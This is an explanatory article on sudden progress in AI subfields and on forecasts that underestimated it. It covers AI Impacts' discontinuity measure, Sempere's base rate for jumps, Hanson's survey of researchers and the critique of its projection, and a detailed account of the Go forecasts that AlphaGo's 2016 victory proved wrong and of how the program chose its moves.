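# Sudden progress in AI subfields and forecasts that underestimated other research groups

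## The two claims and how a jump is measured

David Levy, a former Scottish chess champion, had made public forecasts about game-playing programs since 1968. In February 2016 he wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been wrong to expect that no program would play the board game Go at world-champion strength until about 2035. He said he had not taken into account that Demis Hassabis, the head of the London company DeepMind, would decide to work on computer Go.

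Levy's error is one of several like it in forecasts about single areas of artificial intelligence (AI). An area makes small gains for years, forecasters expect the gains to stay small, and then a large advance arrives, sometimes from a group they had left out or underrated. This has happened in protein structure prediction and competition mathematics as well as in Go.

Explanations of these errors tend to mix two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that progress within an area of AI is uneven, with slow years and sudden advances. The second is that forecasters underestimate what other research groups are doing.

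Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose five laboratories work on a problem, every forecaster knows all five and their budgets, and one laboratory finds a method that nobody expected, including its own staff. Progress is then uneven, even though the forecasters overlooked no one. Now suppose that forty laboratories work on the problem and the best score rises by a steady four points a year. A forecaster who follows only his own laboratory sees it gain one point a year and expects the best score to rise at that rate. His forecast will be three points too low next year and thirty points too low in ten years, without any sudden advance. Forecasters should give wider ranges if the problem is uneven progress, and count the other laboratories if they have overlooked them.

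### Subfields, benchmarks and forecasts

A subfield is an area of AI research, such as computer Go or weather prediction, with its own problem, researchers and measures of success. Researchers in a subfield usually measure progress with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule for comparing systems over time. The state of the art is the best result any system has achieved on a benchmark by a given date. Trend extrapolation means forecasting by extending the past pattern of change, whether it follows a straight line or a curve.

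A careful forecaster assigns probabilities to a range of outcomes and reports them as percentiles. Suppose a forecaster puts the 5th percentile of next year's best score at 40, the 50th at 50 and the 95th at 65. This forecaster sees a 5% chance of a score below 40, a 50% chance of one below 50 and a 5% chance of one above 65. The 50th percentile is the forecaster's median forecast, and the range from the 5th percentile to the 95th, here 40 to 65, is the 90% interval. A group's median forecast is the middle one when its members' forecasts are sorted.

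If the score is then 70, it falls outside the interval. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss this way about once in ten tries, so a single miss is weak evidence of a bad method, but a run of misses on the same side is much harder to explain by luck. Levy gave one date with no interval, so it is unclear how unlikely he thought 2016 was.

### Straight lines, exponentials and S-curves

How large an advance looks depends on the curve the forecaster had fitted to earlier results. Straight-line progress adds the same amount *b* every year, so a score that starts at *a* reaches *a* + *bt* after *t* years. Exponential progress multiplies by the same factor in every period, so a quantity that starts at *a* and doubles every *d* years reaches *a* × 2^(*t*/*d*) after *t* years, and its yearly gains keep growing. S-shaped progress starts almost flat, steepens, and flattens again as it nears a ceiling,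 such as the 100% limit on any percentage score.

A jump is a single advance much larger than the earlier trend predicted, so whether a rise counts as one depends on how the trend is drawn. Suppose a quantity measures 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 in five successive years, and 512 when it is next measured five years later. A straight line from the first figure to the fifth rises by 3.75 a year, so a forecaster who relied on it would see the increase of 496 as about 132 years of progress in five. A forecaster who had noticed the yearly doubling would have expected exactly 512, and would see very fast growth but no jump.

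When progress follows an S-curve, a straight-line forecast can be too low early on and too high later. Suppose the best score on a benchmark in successive years is 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88 and 95%. In the third year, a straight line through the scores so far gives 17% for the next year, but the actual score is 27%. In the fifth year, the score is 50%, up 23 points from the year before. A straight line at that pace passes 100% within three years, but progress slows and the actual score by then is 95%. Scores can also rise steeply because a benchmark gives no credit for a skill until the skill is nearly complete, which is called a threshold effect.

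The choice of curve matters with real data as well. The *Great Eastern*, a nineteenth-century British steamship, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, used the Royal Navy's largest warships as a stand-in for the earlier trend in ship size in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the warships' growth was closer to a hyperbola, a curve that rises towards infinity at a definite date, and the ship was only 11 or 13 years ahead of that curve, depending on the measure of size.

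An analyst who tries enough curves after a jump can usually find one that makes it look expected, so a fair test has to use the curve that a reasonable person would have fitted beforehand.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a jump in years of earlier progress:

size of the jump = (advance ÷ earlier yearly rate) − years since the last data point

If the state of the art had been rising by 2 points a year and then rises by 30 points in one year, the advance equals 30 ÷ 2 = 15 years of progress at the earlier rate. Subtracting the year that passed gives a jump of 14 years. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example with a longer gap, in which a measure stands at 600 units, has been growing by 2 units a year, and reaches 800 five years later. The 200-unit increase equals 100 years of progress, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential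 trend, the same calculation uses doublings instead of units.

Because of the subtraction, AI Impacts counts no jump if a measure stands still for a century and then makes up the century's expected progress at once. A forecaster who had come to expect the standstill to continue would still have been badly wrong, so a low score does not show that an advance was easy to foresee.

The researchers recalculated the earlier rate at each new data point, using only the data before it. They took the average rate between the first and last points of the period that seemed relevant, and assumed a linear or exponential trend unless the data clearly had another shape. In doubtful cases they favored the exponential, which tends to make jumps smaller. When growth seemed to have sped up, they generally waited for the third point before starting a new trend. They also required at least two earlier data points.

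They exclude the first step up from zero. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) illustrates the reason with a brand of scooter. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks.) On the first day of production, the number of these scooters went from zero to one, which is infinitely many years of progress at the earlier rate. The exclusion is sensible, but it limits the method's use on a new benchmark where every earlier system scored zero.

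AI Impacts reports only jumps of ten years or more, and calls those of a hundred years or more large. A jump is "robust" if a researcher judged it a clear departure from an established trend rather than a stray point in noisy or sparse data. Neither of the two AI trends in the investigation contained a ten-year jump. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, where the most striking departure, around 2007 or 2008, was a jump of about four or five years. The other was the error rate in the ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs. AlexNet, whose 2012 result in that contest drew many researchers to neural networks, was only a few years ahead of the trend.

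But the ImageNet trend covered only two years, so "a few years" was about as long as the trend itself. A ten-year threshold suits pyramids and bridges, but in a subfield whose benchmarks last a few years, an advance far below that threshold can still make a three-year forecast badly wrong.

People also commonly call a result early when it comes before experts expected it. Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says that DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a world champion at Go "a decade before many experts thought possible". He is comparing the event with the experts' dates, while AI Impacts compares it with the earlier trend. The two measures can differ widely if the experts had paid little attention to the trend.

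### What AI Impacts found

The investigation covered 38 trends, according to its main page. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), a summary by one of the researchers, gives the number as 37 at the start and 38 at the end. The researchers found at least one jump of ten years or more in 20 of the trends, and traced the jumps to 63 events. Ten of these events produced a robust jump of more than a century, five produced a robust jump of between ten and a hundred years, and the other 48 occurred in trends too unclear for the departure to be remarkable.

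| Event | Measure | Jump, in years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
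| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Paris Gun (German artillery, First World War) | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa2Cu3O7 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

The size of a jump depends heavily on the measure. The telegraph cable of 1858 took 16 hours to carry 98 words, so a ship was still faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. If the measure were the speed of sending long messages, the 2,085-year jump would disappear.

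The investigation's researchers gathered about ninety suggestions of abrupt progress from colleagues, readers and a public bounty, then pursued some for which they could find data. Because they were looking for jumps, their finding that 12 of the 38 trends (32%) contained a large robust jump is not a reliable estimate of how often jumps occur across all technologies. AI Impacts offers its figures only as a loose upper bound on that rate.

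This selection also affects comparisons within the collection, though less. The growth rate changed sharply in fifteen of the trends, and in fourteen of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a forecaster surprised by a jump should not simply assume that growth will continue at the old rate from the new level. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 kelvin a year before the 1987 jump and by 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards.

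Jumps were also more common for some kinds of measures. The 16 trends in product features, such as the size of ships, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Measures closer to the purpose of the whole activity were smoother. Benchmark scores are probably measures of this kind, which would be a reason to expect fewer large jumps in AI, but this group contained only six trends.

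### Sempere's fifty technologies

In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, Nuño Sempere tried to estimate the base rate of jumps, which the AI Impacts collection could not supply. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology, whose editors had presumably not been thinking about jumps. He read about each technology, mostly in its Wikipedia entry, and judged whether its history contained a jump. He answered yes for 19, maybe for 13 and probably not for 18. He called 12 of the possible jumps big, which is 24% of the 50 technologies.

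He assumed that about a third of the twelve "big" jumps would prove "large and robust" on a closer look. That leaves four technologies in fifty, or 8%, which he rounds to 10%. Excluding printing, the big jumps took an average of 88 years to arrive, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if it was younger. That is roughly a 1% chance a year for a technology that has a jump at all. Multiplying this by the 10% gives about a 0.1% chance a year for a technology about which nothing else is known.

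The sample is much better than one assembled by looking for jumps, but the judgements are more subjective. Sempere used no numerical series, and he suspected that his interest in the subject made him see too many jumps. The assumed third is also shaky, because he took it from the 32% of AI Impacts trends that had a large robust jump, and that figure does not directly measure how many big jumps stand up to scrutiny. An AI Impacts researcher replied with a partial check. The group had investigated eight of the fifty technologies and found jumps in three, all of them large and robust. That is close to a third, but eight cases are too few to settle much.

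The same researcher pointed out that some entries on the list are broad (robotics) and others narrow (condoms), and that a broad entry has more places where a jump could occur. Sempere sorted his data by breadth and found big jumps in 24% of each group. His rate is still hard to apply to a subfield of AI, because it describes whole histories, most of them more than a century long, and jumps big enough to stand out in an encyclopedia entry. It does not give a forecaster the chance of a five-year jump on one benchmark by next summer. For AI as a whole, Sempere raised the chance of a large robust jump to about 30%, at perhaps 2% a year, and said that he had not done so in a principled way.

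Another reader objected to the whole exercise, asking whether progress in large ships had been continuous from the point of view of the Aztecs. The reader's point was that a few specialists may watch a number climb smoothly for years while everyone else learns of it only when the effects arrive. This doesn't undermine the AI Impacts measure, because whether a trend is smooth doesn't depend on who is watching it. But it shows why a smooth trend is little comfort to people who weren't following it.

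The discussion also included a case in which the second claim may hold without the first. Sempere had written that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, was "maybe" a jump. Critics answered that OpenAI's researchers had been following a known regularity, that larger models make smaller errors in predicting text, and charts in the GPT-3 paper indicated no jump in that error. Sempere replied that OpenAI had still spent more money and built a much larger model than other groups had, and had done so sooner than he would have expected. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The largest language model before it, which Microsoft had introduced a few months earlier, had 17 billion.

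## Robin Hanson's survey of researchers on their own subfields, 2012–2017

Many subfields of AI have no long numerical record to extrapolate, so a forecaster may have to ask researchers how fast they think work is progressing. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, was an AI researcher at Lockheed and then NASA from 1985 to 1993. In 2012 he presented a paper at a conference on uncertainty in AI. Hanson (2012), in *AI Progress Estimate*, guessed that in twenty years AI's probability-related work had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability, without noticeable acceleration. A few other attendees with twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

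The demonstration that most impressed Hanson at the conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges reviewed 2,247 video-sentence pairs and rated 26.7% of the sentences as true and 7.9% as describing an important event in the video. Hanson thought this was a good result for such a hard problem.

### The question and the answers

Hanson asked other researchers the same question until 2017, usually when he met them at conferences, workshops or private events. He asked how far their subfield had come in the last twenty years, as a fraction of the distance from its starting point to human-level ability. He also asked whether progress was speeding up.

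| Year | Researcher | Subfield | Distance covered in 20 years | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | Steady |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | Steady |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | Steady |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Natural language processing | 20% | No answer |
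| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level 20 years earlier | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early visual processing | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster in the last 2–3 years |
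| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level 20 years earlier, now beyond it | No answer |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Computers had an early advantage in constraint satisfaction, which means finding a solution that meets many conditions at once, such as a timetable with no clashes. Peter Norvig, a director of research at Google, did not give Hanson a percentage in 2014, but said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. He thought deeper question answering still needed much more progress.

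The sample was small and informal, consisting of about fifteen people Hanson happened to meet. Six gave no answer about the pace, perhaps because he had not asked. Meese studies human vision, so he may have meant progress in understanding the brain. Estimates within the same subfield could also differ by a factor of two, as Cardie's and Kautz's did for language.

### From percentages to centuries

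If a subfield covers a fraction *f* of the distance in 20 years, its average speed is *f*/20 a year. The remaining distance is 1 − *f*, so at the same speed the rest takes

years remaining = 20(1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

An answer of 5% gives 20 × 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 380 years, and an answer of 10% gives 180 years. Cardie's answer of 20% gives 80 years for language, and Dollar's answer of under 1% gives more than 1,980 years for grasping. Small differences between low percentages can therefore change the forecast by centuries, and nobody can measure such percentages precisely.

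Hanson concluded in 2012 that at current rates there was probably "at least a century to go, and maybe a great many centuries". He later estimated that half of the subfields would take two to four centuries to reach human level. He expected a broadly capable human-level AI to take longer, because it would probably need human-level ability in most of the subfields.

The forecast depends on the pace of progress staying the same. Nobody who answered in 2012 had noticed any acceleration, but four of the six people who described the pace from 2014 on said it was rising. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists all four in its table, although its introduction mentions only one. Three of the four dated the change to the few years before they answered, which puts its start between about 2011 and 2013, around the time of AlexNet.

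A twenty-year average understates the current speed of a subfield that has recently accelerated. Suppose a subfield has covered 10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, half of it in the last five. At the average speed of half a percentage point a year, the remaining 90% would take 180 years. At the recent speed of one point a year, it would take 90 years, or less if the speed keeps rising.

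AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) applies Hanson's arithmetic to the answers he collected and to a larger 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers. Hanson's sample gave a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI, which is the result for an answer of 5% in 2012 after subtracting the eight years in between. The 107 usable answers from the 2016 survey gave a median of 36 years, and 67% of those respondents said progress was accelerating.

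Much of the gap seems to come from differences in how long respondents had worked in their subfields. The 2016 survey asked about progress since the respondent had entered the subfield, and most had entered it less than ten years before. Their answers gave a median of 24 years. The median was 86 years for people with at least ten years in their subfield and 142 for those with at least twenty, though only eight people had been there that long. The newcomers may have seen only the fast recent years. They may also have overestimated the importance of recent advances. The data don't show which explanation is right, but the first fits the reports of acceleration.

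The 2016 answers were also inconsistent. Answers from people who named machine learning as a whole implied 32 years to reach human level, while answers from people who named narrower subfields implied 44. If machine learning as a whole reached human level, its parts should have reached it too, so the broad estimate should not be shorter. Respondents were probably reporting loose impressions, which the formula turns into dates that look more exact than they are.

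### Why Hanson expected steady progress

Hanson trusted these impressions more than direct predictions of a date. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, he agreed that researchers usually predict human-level AI in forty or fifty years when asked directly. But they give much later dates if asked when most people will lose their jobs. He thought people neglect messy details when they think about something abstract and distant. Someone who has worked on the same problems for twenty years knows which ones are still unsolved.

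Hanson tried to avoid choosing subfields by their success. In 2013 he clarified that respondents should judge a subfield as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he argued, people could define subfields in hindsight around areas of great progress. This is a sensible precaution, although the survey can't cover subfields that human-level AI may need but that do not exist yet.

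The starting date affects whether progress appears to have slowed. Hanson remarked that progress in his own area had arguably slowed over thirty years, because a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl was such a big advance. A twenty-year period ending in 2012 excludes that book.

Hanson argued more broadly that research progress is rarely "lumpy", meaning it seldom comes in a few large pieces. He had written about this in several blog posts, including *How lumpy AI services?* (2019), and he explained in the interview why it matters. If human-level AI is on average 200 years away and depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance of it arriving next year is about 0.5%. If it instead depends on thousands of small advances, the total time might vary by only about 10%, and the chance of it arriving next year is close to zero.

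Hanson's most concrete evidence was citations. Most papers receive few, and the most-cited papers account for a relatively small share of the total. According to Hanson, this pattern is the same in every academic field, even mathematics, which people tend to picture as a few powerful results. He also noted that the performance of the best locomotives has improved fairly smoothly since about 1800, with the biggest jumps making up only a small part of the gains.

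But citations show how often researchers use an idea, not how well the best system performs on a benchmark. Small ideas can accumulate in the literature for years before one team combines them, perhaps with more money or computing power than anyone else. The best score then jumps, even if no single paper dominates the citations. Even if Hanson is right about research as a whole, a forecaster who applied his argument to one benchmark could be badly surprised.

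Hanson accepted part of this. He called AlphaGo "a lump" and said it looked inconsistent with all teams making equal progress at all times, but not with the previous seventy years of computing, which had also produced impressive systems. A sudden advance like this matters more for a forecast about Go than for his own forecast of human-level AI, which would need advances in many subfields and so comes only a little closer with a jump in one.

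Hanson qualified the projection: "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." He used "regime" to mean the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives in the research.

### What the straight line implies about computing power

The computing power available to AI researchers grew roughly a thousandfold over the twenty years that Hanson's respondents described. If that growth helped produce 5% of the progress, then "the same rate of progress" for another 372 years assumes the same growth in every twenty-year period. Over 18.6 such periods, computing power would increase by a factor of 1,000^18.6, or about 10^56.

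Critics of the projection made a more careful estimate, assuming that the world economy would keep growing by 3.5% a year and that the price of computation would keep falling tenfold every 7.7 years. Over 372 years, the available money would grow by a factor of more than 10^5, and each dollar would buy about 10^48 times as much computation. GPT-3's training took about 10^23 arithmetic operations, so the largest training run at the end of the period would take at least 10^76.

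That is vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce the human brain, on any estimate the critics thought reasonable, so they concluded that the straight line must be wrong. The amount also exceeds what all the sunlight ever to reach the Earth could have powered, given the physical limits on computation. The critics sent Hanson a draft of the argument and received no response.

Their explanation was that researchers' sense of how far their field has come does not grow in proportion to the work done. For comparison, $1,000 earning 10% a year takes about 48 years to reach $100,000, a tenth of a million. At the same average pace, the remaining $900,000 would take more than 400 years, but with compound growth it takes only about 24. If AI progress follows growing resources in a similar way, the last 90% could take much less than nine times as long as the first 10%.

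The critics also compared humans with chimpanzees. A chimpanzee's brain is more than a tenth the size of a human's, but researchers would probably rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities at well under 90% of the way to human level. Most of the visible progress may therefore come from the last increases in resources.

One answer to this argument is that computing power may not be the main obstacle. If nobody knows how to build a human-level system, an enormous computer will not help, and the growth in computing power is weak evidence of when one will be built. Hanson could also accept the huge number. He has suggested that better hardware drives better algorithms, because it lets researchers try ideas that previously needed too much computing power, and he has measured the remaining progress in doublings of the economy. On that view, human-level AI may need many more doublings.

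The argument is strongest against the 372-year figure. The same calculation with the 142 years implied by the eight veterans in the 2016 survey gives about 10^43 operations, which the critics still thought extremely high but easier to defend. Also, spending on the largest AI systems had recently grown too fast to continue at that rate for thirty years, so a forecaster can't just replace the straight line with an exponential that continues indefinitely.

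### How the estimates look now

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, graded some of the survey's oldest answers in a comment on the forum LessWrong, under Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022). For analogical reasoning, he gave an OpenAI language model ten letter puzzles like those in Mitchell's research, and it solved nine. In the puzzle it missed, "a" becomes "ab" and the task is to change "z" in the same way. The model answered "z b", and Christiano presumed that the intended answer was "z y".

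Linear extrapolation from Mitchell's 5% gives only 2.5 percentage points of progress in the next ten years. Cardie's 20% for language gives ten points, but Christiano thought the field had gained far more than twenty. Dollar's answer for robotic grasping gives less than half a point. Christiano found progress in this subfield hard to measure, but he thought it was hard to argue for less than ten points and suspected that robots were roughly at human level in simulation. He skipped knowledge representation because he was not sure what the term covered.

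These grades are also impressions, and they come from someone who already thought the survey uninformative. Zack Davis, another commenter on Jotto999's post, warned that deciding afterwards whose views fit events better is too subjective to count as a forecasting record. But he found one clear prediction of Hanson's to check. Hanson had expected AI systems to be able to use Cyc, a large hand-built database of everyday knowledge, well before they could use ordinary human writing, but language models learned from ordinary writing first.

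The straight-line projection failed most clearly for language. Kautz's 2016 estimate implied a gain of about five percentage points by 2026. Garicano, an economist at the London School of Economics, said in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence* in 2026 that translation "seems like a solved problem", although translators' work had not decreased. Translation is only one part of language, but it was one of the two tasks that Norvig described in 2014 as merely usable.

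Progress on analogy is harder to judge, because solving nine letter puzzles is strong evidence of progress on those puzzles but weaker evidence that a model can find a useful analogy between two unfamiliar situations. A low estimate is still easiest to defend for grasping, because robots in 2026 remain well behind people at handling unfamiliar objects outside simulation.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress across AI and found that experts had mostly predicted progress that was too slow. Todd had also done so in March 2025, with figures meant to continue the existing trend.

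Hanson's own timescale had changed little by 2023. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a restatement of his position, in which he still expected a transition to much faster economic growth "sometime in the next few centuries" if past trends continued.

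## Computer Go, 2014–2016

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, each trying to surround more territory. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but in early 2014 the best Go programs still needed a head start against professionals. Two people with long experience of game-playing programs expected that a program would need about ten or twenty more years to beat the best players on equal terms. DeepMind's AlphaGo did it in March 2016.

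### Two forecasts and their reasons

In May 2014, the magazine Wired published a forecast by Rémi Coulom, the programmer of Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs. Asked when a machine would win without a head start, he answered, "I think maybe ten years," and added that he did not like to make predictions. *The Mystery of Go* (2014), a blog post, reproduces part of the article, including this answer. Wired warned that even ten years might be too optimistic, as Oremus (2016) recalled in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*

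One reason for doubt was a study by Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist, which found that players' moves became more predictable as the players got stronger, but less predictable again near professional level. Programs might therefore stall near that level. The same article mentioned that in 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of the chess computer Deep Blue, had also estimated about ten years. His date was nearly right, but he had expected success to come from chess-style search and had dismissed the method that AlphaGo later built on.

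David Levy predicted that the computer victory in Go would come in 2035. He had correctly predicted the year of the computer victory in chess, and that no Go program would win a match against a professional by 1994. In his article for HuffPost UK, he gave two reasons for the late date. Go has 361 possible opening moves, compared with 20 in chess, so looking ahead is far harder. Strong players also often can't explain why a move is good, except in terms like "better shape", which a programmer can't turn into rules. Levy concluded that programmers could not make rapid progress if they could not get this knowledge from experts.

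Levy explained his error by saying that he had not reckoned with Hassabis, "a genius games player", but this explanation is incomplete. He had also wrongly assumed that progress depended on experts explaining themselves. If it had, Hassabis would have faced the same obstacle as everyone else.

### The programs before AlphaGo

A chess program looks several moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches, mainly by counting pieces. A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves and a game lasts about 80 moves, so there are roughly 10^124 possible sequences. Go has about 250 legal moves per position and about 150 moves per game, which gives roughly 10^360 sequences. Programmers also had no quick way to score a Go position, because a stone's value depends on whether it will survive a fight that may last another hundred moves.

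From the mid-2000s, programmers got around the scoring problem with Monte Carlo tree search. In IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, Jonathan Schaeffer and two other Go researchers described the method in four steps:

1. The program follows a promising line of moves through its tree of possible continuations.
2. From the end of that line, it plays random legal moves for both sides until the game is over. Such a simulated game is a playout.
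3. It records the win or loss for every position along the line.
4. It adds a new position to the tree and starts again.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most wins rather than the one with the highest winning percentage, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 playouts are better evidence than 7 wins in 10. The simplest form of the method needs only the rules of the game, so it had already weakened Levy's argument about expert knowledge.

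Amateur ranks rise through the kyu grades to 1 dan and then upwards. The weaker player can receive a handicap of extra stones on the board at the start, and each stone makes up for a difference of about one rank. Crazy Stone had beaten a top professional with a four-stone handicap, which Schaeffer and his colleagues took as the level of a very strong amateur.

Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that the best programs had been gaining about one rank a year. The gains were uneven. In an annual challenge against young players that ended in 2000, the smallest handicap with which a program had won fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, but did not fall in three other years. Most programs were written by one or two people or by a university group.

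At about the time of Coulom's forecast, Schaeffer, another leading researcher, was more optimistic. He and his colleagues wrote that progress had slowed in the previous few years, but he thought a victory over the best players was plausible soon. Ten years earlier, he had not expected one in his lifetime.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how DeepMind built AlphaGo. The researchers started with a neural network, a program whose output depends on many adjustable values called weights. The network received the board as if it were a small image and gave a probability for each legal move. The researchers trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS, an online Go server, adjusting the weights to make the players' actual moves more probable.

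The network predicted the human move in 57% of positions it had not seen before, compared with 44.4% for the best result from another research group. This removed the obstacle Levy had named, because the network could learn patterns from experts' moves without anyone explaining them. Its predictions also reduced the number of moves worth searching.

A copy of this network then played about 1.28 million games against earlier versions of itself. After each batch of games, the researchers changed the weights to make winning moves more probable and losing moves less probable. The new version won more than 80% of its games against the original. It also won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, without looking ahead. The best earlier network, trained only on human moves, had won 11% against Pachi.

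The researchers then trained another network to estimate who would win from a given position. They first used positions from human games, but the network memorized the games. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same result, so they provide much less information than the same number of positions from different games. The researchers therefore generated 30 million games of self-play and trained the network on a single position from each. This brought the two errors close together, at 0.226 on the training games and 0.234 on new ones. AlphaGo now had a quick way to score positions, which earlier programs had lacked.

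Tree search combined the two networks. At each step through the tree, AlphaGo chose the move *a* with the highest value of

*Q*(*a*) + *u*(*a*), where *u*(*a*) is proportional to *P*(*a*) ÷ (1 + *N*(*a*))

Here *Q* is the average result of the move so far, *P* is its probability according to the move-prediction network, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore began with moves a strong human might play, then relied more on results as they came in. For *P*, the network trained on human moves worked better than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because humans choose from a wider range of promising moves.

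When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo scored it as

*V* = (1 − λ)*v* + λ*z*

where *v* is the value network's estimate, *z* is the result of one fast playout, and λ was 0.5. A win counts as +1 and a loss as −1. If the network's estimate is 0.4 but the playout ends in a loss, the score is 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.3. The program added this score to the averages of all the moves that led to the position, and at the end it played the move it had tried most often.

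### The matches and the ratings

Fan Hui was a professional and had won the European championship three years in a row. From 5 to 9 October 2015, he played five formal games against AlphaGo and lost them all. He also played five informal games with much less time to think and won two. The two sides had agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

In March 2016, AlphaGo played Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the best players in the world, and won four games out of five. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* ends its account in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player.

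Silver and colleagues also used Elo ratings, which express differences in strength as chances of winning, to compare the 2015 version with other programs. They anchored the scale to Fan Hui's existing rating. A player rated 230 points above another should win 79% of their games, and on KGS this gap corresponds to about one amateur dan. In the hardware tests listed here, AlphaGo had two seconds a move, while Crazy Stone and Zen, its main commercial rival, had five.

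| Player | Ordinary processors (CPUs) | Graphics processors (GPUs) | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zen | 8 | 0 | 1,888 |
| Crazy Stone | 32 | 0 | 1,929 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| AlphaGo, one machine | 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| Fan Hui | – | – | 2,908 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| AlphaGo, many machines | 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

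The single-machine version with eight GPUs won 494 of 495 games against other programs. It also gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap, the same handicap Crazy Stone had needed against a professional, and won 77% of those games.

### What an outsider could have known

In May 2014, a reader of *The Mystery of Go* asked in a comment whether anyone had tried playing Go with deep neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning from rewards, such as wins and losses). The reader did not expect this combination to match the best programs, but AlphaGo later used it. Another reader thought ten more years "should do the trick", but found the date hard to predict because budgets for Go research were very small. He did not discuss what would happen if someone with a large budget took an interest.

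*Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (Clark and Storkey, December 2014) provided much stronger evidence. Its networks, trained at the University of Edinburgh, predicted 41.1% of expert moves in one collection of games and 44.4% in another. The networks consistently beat GNU Go, an older program that did not use Monte Carlo search. Larger networks were almost always more accurate, and the main limit was computing time.

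The same month, *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, 2014) reported 55% accuracy. The smallest network won 3.4% of its games against GNU Go, and the largest won 97.2%. Without any search, the largest also played about as well as Pachi did when limited to searching about two million positions a move.

Two of the four researchers worked at DeepMind, including David Silver, who later led the work on AlphaGo. The team had trained the network on 50 GPUs and said their overall goal was to build a strong Go program. They had already added tree search, and the combination beat the network alone in 87% of games. They expected further improvement. Google had paid £400 million for DeepMind, by Levy's figure, so a lack of money was unlikely to hold the team back.

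An outsider who read this paper in January 2015 could have learned who was working on the problem, what they wanted to build and roughly how. That wasn't enough to predict a victory that October, but it was a good reason to move a forecast of 2024 or 2035 much earlier. Coulom gave Wired his forecast seven months before the paper appeared, so he could not have used it. Levy could have, but by his own account he had been telling people 2035 for years, and he mentioned no revision before AlphaGo's victory.

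The part of the method that was already public also contributed more to AlphaGo's strength. Silver and colleagues tested single-machine versions of AlphaGo with some components removed. The full program had a rating of 2,890, which fell to 2,416 without the value network, 2,077 without the move-prediction network, and 1,457 without either. The version without the value network used only move prediction, playouts and tree search, all of which were public by the end of 2014, and it was almost 500 points stronger than Crazy Stone.

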